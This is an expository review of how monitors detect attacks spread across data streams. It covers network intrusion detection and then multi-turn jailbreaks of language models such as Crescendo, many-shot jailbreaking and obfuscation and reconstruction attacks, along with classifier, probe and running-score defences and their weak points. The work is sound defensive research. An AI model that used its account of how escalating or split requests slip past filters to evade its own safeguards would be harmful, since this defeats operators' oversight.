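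The researchers correctly concluded that all three remained vulnerable to both insertion and evasion, but the risk varied a great deal. Snort's errors with IP fragments allowed only insertion, and the one evasion the researchers found against it required sending overlapping TCP data to a Solaris computer. Zeek's single TCP policy matched Windows perfectly but failed against every other operating system family.

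Changes in operating systems are part of the explanation. Windows and Linux both reassembled overlapping IPv4 fragments when Novak tested them in 2005, but both ignored such fragments in the same test twenty years later. TCP behaviour had hardly changed, which helps explain why Snort and Suricata did so well on TCP.

Age was only one of the causes. Novak's IPv4 test had put all the overlaps into one long sequence, and the 2025 tests showed that an operating system may treat an overlap differently when it occurs alone. Suricata also had an error in its version of the BSD description, which its developers fixed after the researchers reported it.

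The results may understate the problem, because the researchers assumed that the administrator had chosen the right setting for every computer. But some routers and firewalls discard or reassemble fragments in transit, so an attacker's overlapping fragments may not arrive as sent. The researchers also knew of no systematic study of how often contradictory overlaps occur in real traffic, or how many are harmless.

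Aubard and colleagues then tested what happens when three pieces overlap. Two pieces can be arranged in 13 ways, including those without an overlap, but three can be arranged in 409. Among 23 implementations, including software for small embedded devices, they found as many as 15 different patterns of behaviour. They also found eight outright errors, some in Snort and Suricata.

Snort and Suricata had applied their rules for two pieces to any larger number. The researchers could predict the handling of three pieces from the handling of two for only 25 of the 61 protocol implementations they examined. More careful versions of the old descriptions would therefore not be enough. *Overlapping data in network protocols* recommends that all operating systems adopt the same policy, so that the ambiguity slowly disappears as people install new versions.

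### What encryption hides

All these methods work only if the monitor can read the data. Most websites now use TLS, the encryption protocol behind addresses that begin with "https". A monitor can still reassemble a TCP stream that carries TLS, but the result is unreadable, so a search for "phf" won't find the request. QUIC, a newer protocol that many websites use in place of TCP, also encrypts the numbers that a monitor would need to put the data in order.

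The monitor can still record which addresses communicate, when, and how much data they exchange. It can often also read parts of the opening exchange, such as the name of the website. Older versions of TLS send the server's certificate, which identifies its owner, unencrypted, and some detectors extract and inspect it. This inspection still depends on reassembly. According to *Overlapping data in network protocols*, an attacker could use overlapping data to spoil the monitor's copy of the certificate.

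An organisation can regain access by having a gateway decrypt the traffic, search it and encrypt it again. This works only for computers that the organisation has configured to trust the gateway, and it fails if the sender has already encrypted the data separately. Anyone who breaks into the gateway can also read all the traffic it decrypts. Handley and colleagues accepted that a monitor or normaliser can do little to prevent secret communication if an attacker controls a computer at each end of a connection.

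The monitor can instead run on the recipient, where the data has to be decrypted anyway. It can then use the recipient's own reassembled stream, so the two no longer reassemble overlapping packets differently. Handley and colleagues thought this gave up the main advantage of network detection, which is that a site can protect all its computers by watching a few links. Cheng and colleagues describe a compromise in which a web server decodes each request and sends the readable version to the IDS. The site keeps a central monitor, but every server has to cooperate with it.

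## Harmful requests spread over the turns of one conversation

Encryption can stop a network monitor from reading traffic, but a company that runs a chatbot receives every message in readable form. But joining a user's messages, as an intrusion detection system (IDS) does with packets, may not reveal a harmful request. Joining the letters of "maple" reveals the banned word, whereas a user's messages may contain nothing objectionable even when read in sequence, because the harmful text is in the model's replies.

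### How earlier text changes the answer

The meaning of a later message often depends on earlier ones. A stateless filter checks each message alone, so it can't determine whether "it" in "How long does it take?" refers to baking bread or forging a passport.

In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) measured this effect in a three-message conversation with Llama 2 70B. The last message asked for a paragraph with a swear word, referring back to the word without naming it. The probability that the model would comply was 99.9% with both earlier messages and 17.3% without the first. It fell below 1% when the researchers reworded the last message to specify the word. This is a single mild example, and they estimated compliance from the first word of the reply.

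The model's own replies also become part of its input, and it tends to continue in the same direction. In the same example, the researchers cut the model's previous reply to its first sentence and then restored the rest one sentence at a time. The probability of compliance generally rose with each restored sentence, except for those in which the model had noted that the word was controversial. It still reached 100% when they left out the most influential sentence. *SafeMT* (2025) found that models that handle images were also more likely to give a harmful reply after describing a sensitive picture in their own words.

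Long contexts can also weaken trained refusals, even when everything arrives in one message. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 15 leading models with harmful requests broken into fragments and scattered through long texts. The models usually refused the same requests when they were stated openly, but refused less often when they had to infer the aim from the fragments, particularly in longer texts. They could often piece together harmless requests split up in the same way, so the problem seems to be a failure to refuse rather than a failure to understand. Letting the models reason for longer helped somewhat.

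Length doesn't have a uniform effect, however. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested a small number of AI agents and found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably as the context grew, rising for some models.

### The 2024 experiments

Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft called their attack Crescendo. It starts with a harmless question on a related subject and gradually moves towards the forbidden question, building on the model's replies. They automated it by having GPT-4 write the attacker's messages and judge the results. Each run lasted at most ten rounds, and they did ten runs for each of 50 harmful tasks.

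On average, 56.2% of runs succeeded against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Google's Gemini Pro. At least one of the ten runs succeeded on 98% of the tasks for GPT-4 and on all of them for Gemini Pro.

When the target model refused a question, the program removed the question and the refusal from the history that the model received, then tried another question. A monitor that reads only this history would miss the failed attempts, so the service would need its own log to find them.

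Crescendo's last step is often easier to detect than the earlier ones because the finished reply may be openly harmful. In a separate manual test on Google's chat service, an output filter reacted to Gemini Pro's replies on two of ten tasks.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues studied the effect of length in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). Their attack is a single long prompt with many invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the question that the attacker wants answered. On several tasks it never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. The researchers found that the effect of adding examples followed a power law:

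average of −log P(harmful reply) = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and C, α and K are constants fitted to the model and task. The left side is large when a harmful reply is unlikely, and it falls as n grows, at a rate set by α. Standard safety training made a harmful reply less likely when there were no examples, but it didn't reduce α, so attackers needed a longer prompt but could still succeed with one that was long enough. Performance on harmless tasks improved similarly with more examples, which suggests that the attack relies on the model's general ability to learn from its prompt. It may be difficult to remove the weakness without damaging that ability.

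A many-shot jailbreaking prompt looks like a long conversation but arrives as one message, so a stateless filter receives all of it. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a shorter account of the work, reports that classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. The attack is good evidence that long contexts can weaken refusals, but it doesn't show whether spreading a request over several turns helps an attacker.

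In the third study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced human testers from the company Scale AI attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Up to three testers separately tried each of 240 harmful requests, and each tester had 30 minutes per request. Human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the apparent successes.

Against the three open-source defences, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated single-turn attacks combined. Against the fourth, Cygnet, they succeeded on 70.4% of the requests, although its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. About 92% of the successful attempts took more than one turn.

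These results show that a low score against automated single-turn attacks didn't guarantee safety against a determined person. It's unclear how much of the difference came from the extra turns, because the testers could send as many messages as they liked and nobody tested how well they would have done with only one. The researchers warned against comparing the two success rates directly. They also tested the models without separate filters, so the results apply only to trained refusals.

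A later study, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), found a similar gap using a program instead of human attackers. It tested circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. In earlier work, a range of unfamiliar single-turn attacks had an average success rate of 3.8% against this defence, but in this study 54.2% of automated Crescendo attempts succeeded. The researchers found that the automated judges sometimes counted replies that didn't meet the definition of success, so the true figure may be lower.

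### How newer models fare

Newer models resist these attacks better, but the published success rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five multi-turn attacks under the same conditions on 159 harmful requests. Each attack had at most ten exchanges with the model and counted as a success only if three automated judges agreed. Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of the requests against GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and on 18.3% against GPT-5, released in 2025. The most successful attack on GPT-5 succeeded on 25.2%.

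Success rates were much higher without these controls. One method's success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% according to its own judge, but 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. Another's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 56.6% to 31.8% when the limit dropped from 50 exchanges to ten. Zhang and colleagues add that results for commercial models may partly reflect the safeguards around them.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues also found that the strongest version of an attack they tested succeeded 82% of the time against GPT-4o and 47% against Gemini 3.1 Flash.

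Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, tested even newer models with attacks involving payments instead of harmful information. Uchibeke collected 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to trick a payment agent, and replayed them on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The models received each attack both as the final message alone and as the full sequence of messages.

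Three versions of the agent were allowed to pay only some recipients. With no outside check on payments, money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about 0.2%. In one version, 111 of the 113 forbidden payments from the full sequences came from a single group of attempts that used forged receipts. Most other kinds of attack gained nothing from the extra turns. But the replayed messages were fixed, and a live attacker who adapted to each model's replies might do better.

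### Which attacks depend on earlier messages

In their August 2026 survey, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues classified 45 multi-turn methods by how the attacker organises the request. The table lists the four kinds and the minimum a monitor would have to read to detect each.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker varies | What a monitor has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | The content of successive messages, so that earlier ones prepare for later ones | The conversation |
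| Strategy refinement | The approach to a request that usually stays the same | One message for preset plans and most methods that optimise against feedback; usually the conversation for methods run by AI agents |
| Trajectory branching | Several related versions of a conversation, explored together | The related versions, compared with each other |
| Session splitting | The parts of a task, sent to separate sessions | All the sessions, linked |

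A stateless filter is most likely to catch strategy refinement. If the attacker keeps making much the same request in different ways, the filter can judge the request each time it appears. Escalation is harder to catch because the evidence is spread over the conversation. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) therefore built a detector that reads the whole conversation (*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*).

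The survey's categories overlap and aren't fully consistent. It lists Crescendo both as escalation, which a monitor needs the conversation to detect, and as strategy refinement, for which it says one message is enough. Its later discussion says strategy refinement also commonly requires the conversation. An operator who wants to catch Crescendo should therefore plan to monitor the conversation, not just single messages. The researchers based these requirements on analysis of the methods and didn't test them with working monitors.

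The survey leaves out single prompts that contain invented dialogue, so many-shot jailbreaking isn't among the 45 it covers. This exclusion fits the distinction between stateful and stateless detection, because a many-shot prompt doesn't depend on any earlier message.

### More turns or more tries

A ten-turn conversation gives an attacker up to ten chances to succeed. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) argues that when researchers count success at any of N turns, the fair comparison is with N single-turn attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

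1 − (1 − p)^N

If a single-turn attempt succeeds 10% of the time, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of at least one success. A ten-turn attack that succeeds half the time would therefore look five times as effective as one single-turn attempt, but it would be less likely to succeed than ten of them.

The original Crescendo results allow a comparison of this kind. Russinovich and colleagues also tested their own version of many-shot jailbreaking, with ten attempts per task. One Crescendo run of up to ten rounds succeeded 56.2% of the time against GPT-4, while at least one of ten many-shot prompts succeeded on 86% of the tasks. For Gemini Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 88%. Crescendo was clearly better if a whole run counts as one try, but not if each round does. The comparison is rough because each many-shot prompt was far longer than a normal message.

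These results also show that the formula can overstate how much extra attempts help. A single many-shot prompt succeeded against GPT-4 37% of the time on average. If attempts were independent and all had that same chance, at least one of ten would have succeeded on 99% of the tasks. The actual figure was lower because some tasks were much harder than others, and repeated attempts at a hard task tend to all fail.

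Other work suggests that jailbreaks don't need separate turns to succeed. *M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts and found that these could work as well as the original conversations or better. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained attackers against an AI agent, and their peak success rate was 73.1% with one turn and 77.4% with up to three.

More tries don't explain everything, though. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) tested a multi-turn attack that keeps a record of earlier failures, with every method limited to 20 queries per run. Against GPT-4o, one run of the new attack succeeded on 24.4% of the requests, while the best competing method reached 15.6% in five runs. The new attack had the same advantage on two other models. This is strong evidence that the way an attacker uses feedback matters. But attackers can also use feedback from one single-turn attempt in the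 next, without a shared conversation.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues compared gradual escalation with asking directly and with repeating a refused request in slightly different words. Against GPT-4o, asking directly succeeded 12% of the time, repetition 18% and escalation 71%. The other three models showed the same pattern. Escalation therefore worked much better than repetition, but the repeated requests were made in one conversation, with the model's earlier refusals still in context, so they weren't independent tries.

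A second experiment kept the number of turns fixed and changed the order of the preparatory questions. Questions that grew steadily more harmful succeeded 82% of the time on Llama 3, compared with 48% in random order and 46% when the questions all stayed mild. Llama 3 was the only model for which order clearly made a large difference. On each of the other six, at least one alternative came within eight percentage points of the success rate of the steadily more harmful questions.

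Extra turns may add little unless the attacker responds to the model. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tested whether models would break rules set by a business that uses them. GPT-4o broke the rules in 0.2% of single-turn tests and 0.1% of simple multi-turn tests, but in 25.1% of tests where an AI agent planned the conversation. The five other models broke the rules in 37.6% to 84.4% of the agent-planned tests. The study didn't allow the same number of tries in each type of test, so some of this increase may come from extra tries.

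Not all comparisons of single prompts and conversations agree. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt in each format and found that conversations exposed more failures. But it grouped the conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, so it may have favoured conversations already known to work. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that the better format depended on the task and the model, although later turns always uncovered some new failures. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reports that even identical content can give different results when sent in one turn or spread over several, and protection against one format doesn't guarantee protection against the other.

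Overall success rates and average turn counts can't show whether Crescendo works because it escalates gradually or because each turn is another try. *PsychoPass* (2026) collected 7,525 Crescendo runs with a limit of eight turns. Of these, 69.6% succeeded, after an average of 3.3 turns. If every turn had the same 14% chance of success, about 70% of runs would succeed within eight turns, after an average of 3.7 turns. The real figures are close to these, so they are consistent with repeated tries, but gradual escalation could produce similar figures. They do suggest that very long contexts had little to do with Crescendo's success.

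Multi-turn attacks seem to work partly because they allow more tries and partly because attackers can use the model's replies. A long exchange isn't necessary to get past a model's refusals. Most of these studies, though, measured success against the model rather than against a filter. Ten single prompts may work as well against the model as one ten-turn conversation, but each prompt usually has to contain the whole request, so a stateless filter at least receives it. The filter may still fail to recognise the request, since *M2S* found that condensed prompts could also get past specialised guardrail models.

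If many successes come from repeated tries, a better stateless filter is more useful than the multi-turn results suggest. Cutting the success rate per try from 10% to 1% would reduce the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries from 65% to about 10%. Operators could also limit the number of refused requests, which would require storing only a count. The count would have to cover the whole account, because an attacker could otherwise reset it by starting a new session.

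*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that limiting the number of attempts could significantly improve the security of models that were already fairly robust but did little for weaker ones. With only ten attempts per request, its attack succeeded on every request against Qwen3 8B and on 96% against Llama 3.1 70B.

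## Monitors that read the whole conversation

Counting refusals doesn't help when every message in an attack looks harmless and the model answers them all. To catch such an attack, a monitor can reread the conversation at every turn or update a short running record, such as a single risk score.

### Giving a filter the earlier messages

The simplest approach is to give existing detectors the earlier conversation without improving the detectors themselves. Microsoft did this in 2024, after its researchers discovered Crescendo, an attack its standard prompt filter had missed. Microsoft reports that this change alone made Crescendo significantly less effective, but it gives no success rates or false positive rates, so the size of the gain is unknown.

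Microsoft also added a separate AI detector trained on examples of attacks. The company argues that a separate system avoids being influenced by malicious instructions, although the detector still has to read them.

### From two classifiers to one

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early system in which separate classifiers read the user's input and the model's output. Anthropic trained both on examples that Claude generated from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

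Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week. The system held for five days, then four participants got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all questions about a subject. The most successful strategies included using ciphers and replacing harmful words with innocent ones.

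Such tricks work well when one classifier reads only the user's input and another reads only the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters the pieces of a request through harmless material, such as computer code, and has the model put them together. The input classifier misses the request for much the same reason that the 1998 detectors missed "phf" in fragments. In an output obfuscation attack, the model writes its answer in code words, and the output classifier receives the reply without the message that explains them.

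These disguises also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The researchers found the variation worrying because it suggests attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which first judges the prompt, then checks the reply in batches of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as the model produces them. Each check includes the conversation that led to the reply, so a code word appears alongside its explanation. This required no special training. The researchers gave the existing input classifier both sides of the conversation and dropped the output classifier. The new setup cost about 50% more to run because a larger model now had to read every reply.

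Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems by offering rewards to people who could break them. The testers looked for a method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an answer from an unprotected model. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

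The testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by roughly half. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took 27 hours on average to find. The testers found only one that did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

Two vulnerabilities are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the old system, the testers would have found about four on average in that many queries, and would have found two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The two systems also protected different Claude models, though the researchers doubt this made much difference.

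### Checking most traffic cheaply

A cascade reduces compute by running a lightweight classifier on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on the exchanges the first one flags. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the first classifier used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The pair therefore used about 43% as much compute as running the second classifier on everything (1/3 + 1/10). With a newer model and other engineering improvements, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier.

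A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the operator can set that stage's threshold low. A miss is more serious because the better classifier never receives the exchange. The researchers therefore chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of the attacks in their own collections.

Testers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. No single method drew out detailed enough answers to all eight questions. But experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty results are therefore better evidence of how the systems compare than of what a skilled and well-equipped attacker could do.

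### Reading the model's activations

The final system replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each token. The probe multiplies these by learned weights to estimate the probability that the exchange is harmful:

p(t) = σ(W·ψ(t) + b)

Here ψ(t) contains the activations from every layer of the model at token t. W holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the raw score into a probability.

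The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The activations at each token also depend on the earlier text in the context window, so a probe can use the conversation without rereading it.

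A single token can produce a high score for no good reason, and one false alarm is enough to block the rest of a reply. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the raw score, z(t) = W·ψ(t) + b, over the latest 16 tokens:

average(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 8. The 8 alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average, −3.25, gives about 4%. A passage that is really harmful should score high for many tokens in a row, so averaging does little to hide it. In live use, the probe instead uses an average that gives older tokens steadily less weight, because that requires storing only one number.

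Training was also difficult because each example had one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin in exactly the same way as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate towards 50% throughout the shared opening. The researchers instead weighted each token's error by the exponential of its averaged score, so tokens the probe scores as harmless count for very little and confident alarms count heavily. The probe can therefore score the opening of an escalating conversation as harmless and still raise an alarm later.

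Researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges that human testers had produced while attacking earlier systems. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, nearly as low a rate as for the classifier that uses more compute, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone. The exchanges stopped at 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't show how the probe performs in very long conversations.

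In the production version, the probe monitors all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the classifier. The final score for those exchanges weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%.

| System | Cost, with the old system as 100% | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
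| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The final system uses less than one-fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier does. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. Together, the three newer systems had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. This combined result is stronger evidence than any single comparison, although the rewards, questions and protected models changed between tests.

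The 0.05% refusal rate comes from running the system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. It covers all queries, including any real attacks. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with the 0.38% reported for the original 2025 classifiers, but their own version of that older design refused only 0.073%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one, and the change to the final system mainly saved money.

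All of these tests concerned weapons that few ordinary users ask about. The testers could also use any method they liked, so the results don't isolate how well the system handles a request split over several turns.

### Finding an attack in a long conversation

Cyberattacks are harder to monitor than weapons questions because attackers and defenders ask for similar things. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise harmful cybersecurity requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes examined only the input. They trained most of the probes without long prompts, because including them made training 22 times more expensive. They then tested these probes on prompts that could approach a million tokens.

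The results depended heavily on how each probe combined its token scores. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Probe with 20 scoring heads, highest token score from each | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 9.8% |
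| Probe using the highest average over any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Averaging the scores over the whole prompt almost always missed the attack, because a short harmful request barely changes the average of a huge text. Taking the highest token score caught every long attack but flagged most of the harmless prompts, since a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. Averaging over a small moving window was the best compromise of the three.

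The researchers made the long attacks by placing a complete harmful request before, after or inside a large body of computer code. This tests whether a probe can find a request in a long prompt, but not whether it can piece together a request split across a conversation.

The multi-turn conversations are more relevant, but they were synthetic and escalated until they were explicitly malicious. The ten-token probe missed 26.3% of them, compared with 8.6% of short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer but flagged about one in five harmless conversations about security. The rates for harmless conversations are rough, because every published one is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests a very small test set.

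Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade that used Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain, about 8% of the time. The cascade had a lower overall error than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The researchers caution that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

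### Keeping a running score

A monitor can avoid rereading by scoring each turn once and adding the result to a total that gradually fades:

S(t) = d·S(t−1) + s(t)

Here s(t) is the risk score of the current turn and S(t) is the running total, which starts at zero. The constant d, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old total remains after each turn. The service has to store only one number per conversation.

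Suppose a stateless filter blocks any message that scores 0.5 or more, and an attacker's five messages score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. The filter passes all of them. If a monitor multiplies its running total by d = 0.8 before adding each new score, the total goes from 0.20 to 0.46, 0.67, 0.93 and 1.15, and a monitor with a limit of 1.0 raises an alarm at turn 5.

If a harmless conversation about a sensitive subject scores 0.25 at every turn, its total also passes 1.0, at turn 8. When every turn has the same score s, the total approaches s/(1 − d), which is 5s in this example. Any conversation that keeps scoring above 0.2 will therefore trigger an alarm if it lasts long enough.

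Lowering d would prevent some of these alarms but make each turn's contribution shrink faster. Even when d is 0.8, a turn's contribution falls to 11% of its original size after ten more turns. Designers of network detectors faced a similar choice about when to delete records of idle connections.

*SafeDream* (2026) subtracts a baseline instead. It uses CUSUM, a statistical method from the 1950s for detecting when a series of measurements has changed:

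G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + Λ(t) − κ)

Λ(t) is the turn's risk score r converted to log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), and κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. A turn of average risk adds nothing, and the total can't fall below zero. If harmless turns have an average risk score of 0.25 in the example above, the harmless conversation's total stays at zero. The attack's total reaches 0.25, 0.50, 1.20 and 1.89 on its second to fifth turns. When the total is just below the limit, *SafeDream* runs a further check.

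However, the baseline has to suit the user. A toxicologist whose ordinary questions score 0.3 would add 0.25 to the running total at every turn and eventually cross any fixed limit. *SafeDream* cites a proof that CUSUM gives the shortest detection delay for a given false alarm rate, but the proof assumes known statistical patterns before and after the change, which an attacker has no reason to follow.

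*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) adds points for particular patterns. By default, it adds 0.2 when the risk scores have risen for at least three turns in a row, which may indicate escalation, and 0.7 when at least three consecutive pairs of messages are very similar, which may mean the user is retrying a refused request. The blocking threshold is also 0.7, so repetition alone can block a user. Someone rewording a harmless request could trigger the same rule, although it ignores messages shorter than 20 tokens.

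All of these formulas depend on some sign of risk in the individual turns. They suit gradual escalation, in which several messages look slightly suspicious. They can't detect "maple" sent one letter per turn if each letter scores zero, because the total is also zero.

### Combining a score with the full history

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, calculate a score for each turn but also reread the conversation. One language-model check rates the current message from 1 to 5. Another reads the history and decides whether it shows malicious intent. A third, which runs only in some cases, decides whether the model's last reply could help someone cause harm. The system combines them as follows:

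F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × √(αH² + βE²)

R is the rating of the current message. H and E are the results of the history and reply checks from the previous turn. Each equals a fixed positive number if the check found a problem and zero if it didn't. α and β set their weights. The history counts fully when the current message looks harmless (R = 1) and not at all when it has the maximum rating (R = 5).

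If F hasn't decreased over three turns, the system adds a penalty. It answers normally up to a score of 2.0, answers under extra safety constraints up to 3.5, and refuses above that. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in the conversation.

In tests on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two automated multi-turn attacks succeeded 73% to 100% of the time without a defence and 0.2% to 4.0% of the time with THRD.

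For comparison, the researchers applied two single-turn defences separately at every turn. These were nearly as good against Tempest, which succeeded at most 6.7% of the time, but much worse against X-Teaming, whose success rate reached 86.2% in one test. Both attacks take several turns, so whether a monitor needs memory depends on the specific attack.

Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure how much each one protected against X-Teaming. Without the history check, the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 1.6% to 26.1%. Without the rule of permanent refusal, it rose to 5.2%. Shuffling the earlier turns made little difference against Tempest, whose success rate rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other. In the Tempest conversations, most of the useful evidence seems to have been in the messages' content rather than their order.

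On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, THRD raised the refusal rate from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama. XSTest consists of single prompts, so it doesn't show how often a long harmless conversation would trigger the permanent refusal. The checks took about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 on Llama, most of it spent rereading the conversation history.

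### Synthetic conversations and misleading scores

In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) tried to replace the full history with a few measurements. They call harm that develops over several acceptable-looking turns "Conversational Risk Accumulation". Their monitor tracks how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed, and whether it is refusing less often.

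To test it, they generated 1,200 synthetic eight-turn conversations. Half were attacks, and half were harmless conversations on matching topics. The equal length mattered because in an older dataset they examined, every escalating attack had three turns and every other conversation had one, so counting turns gave a perfect AUC of 1.0.

A weighted sum of the three measurements performed poorly on the new test, with an AUC of 0.598. At a threshold that caught 90% of attacks, it flagged 66.7% of the harmless conversations. A small neural network that learned how the measurements changed from turn to turn did far better, with an AUC of 0.993 and a false positive rate of 0.8%.

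Much of that success came from recognising the wording of the templates used to generate the conversations. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the templates, the network's AUC fell to 0.829 and its false positive rate rose to 42.5%. A version trained to ignore differences between types of attack kept an AUC of 0.919 on both the original and paraphrased sets, but it still flagged 17.5% of the harmless paraphrased conversations.

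The detector also performed poorly on kinds of attack that it hadn't been trained on. In one test its AUC was 0.000, so it ranked every harmless conversation as riskier than every attack. The attacks in that test gathered information about invented people, while the harmless conversations discussed famous historical figures, and the software that counted disclosed names recognised the famous ones more often. Training on more kinds of attack helped, but the average AUC was still only 0.628 when the detector was trained on four kinds and tested on a fifth.

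Mishra and colleagues tested the network on real conversations: 750 attacks from an existing collection and 222 ordinary chats, all with three user messages. Although it had trained only on synthetic data, the network ranked these conversations well, with an AUC of 0.919. But at the threshold chosen on the synthetic data, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.8%. An operator would therefore need realistic examples to set the threshold. The attacks and chats came from different collections, so the network may have learned to separate their styles.

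Topic drift was an especially unreliable measure because people often change the subject in harmless chats. The simple weighted sum ranked most of these chats as riskier than the attacks.

The claim that the detector could catch every attack with almost no false alarms is not reliable, because the reported results are inconsistent. For one version of the detector, the text gives a false positive rate of zero on ordinary chats, but the accompanying table gives 60%. In another table, the detector flags all of the ordinary chats at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. Recall also rises from 90% to 100% between those thresholds, although a stricter threshold can't catch more attacks in the same test.

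Classifiers that read the full transcript were generally stronger. GPT-4o-mini perfectly separated harmful from harmless synthetic conversations. Qwen3Guard, a small open safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.997 on the real conversations. Llama Guard 3, a similar classifier from Meta, scored 0.996 on synthetic conversations but only 0.695 on real ones, so reading the full transcript doesn't guarantee a good result.

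### Learning which turns matter

The detector from Hu and colleagues keeps more information than a running score without processing the whole conversation as one long text. A language model turns each message into a numerical summary. A second network then compares the summaries and can also use individual words from any message. This structure, called hierarchical attention, lets the detector give more weight to the messages that matter most.

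The researchers trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others. Most of the harmless test conversations came from public collections, but some were synthetic and made to resemble attacks. The attacks included both published datasets and synthetic conversations. The table compares the detector with general-purpose models prompted to do the same job.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
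|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical attention | 92.1% | 2.8% |
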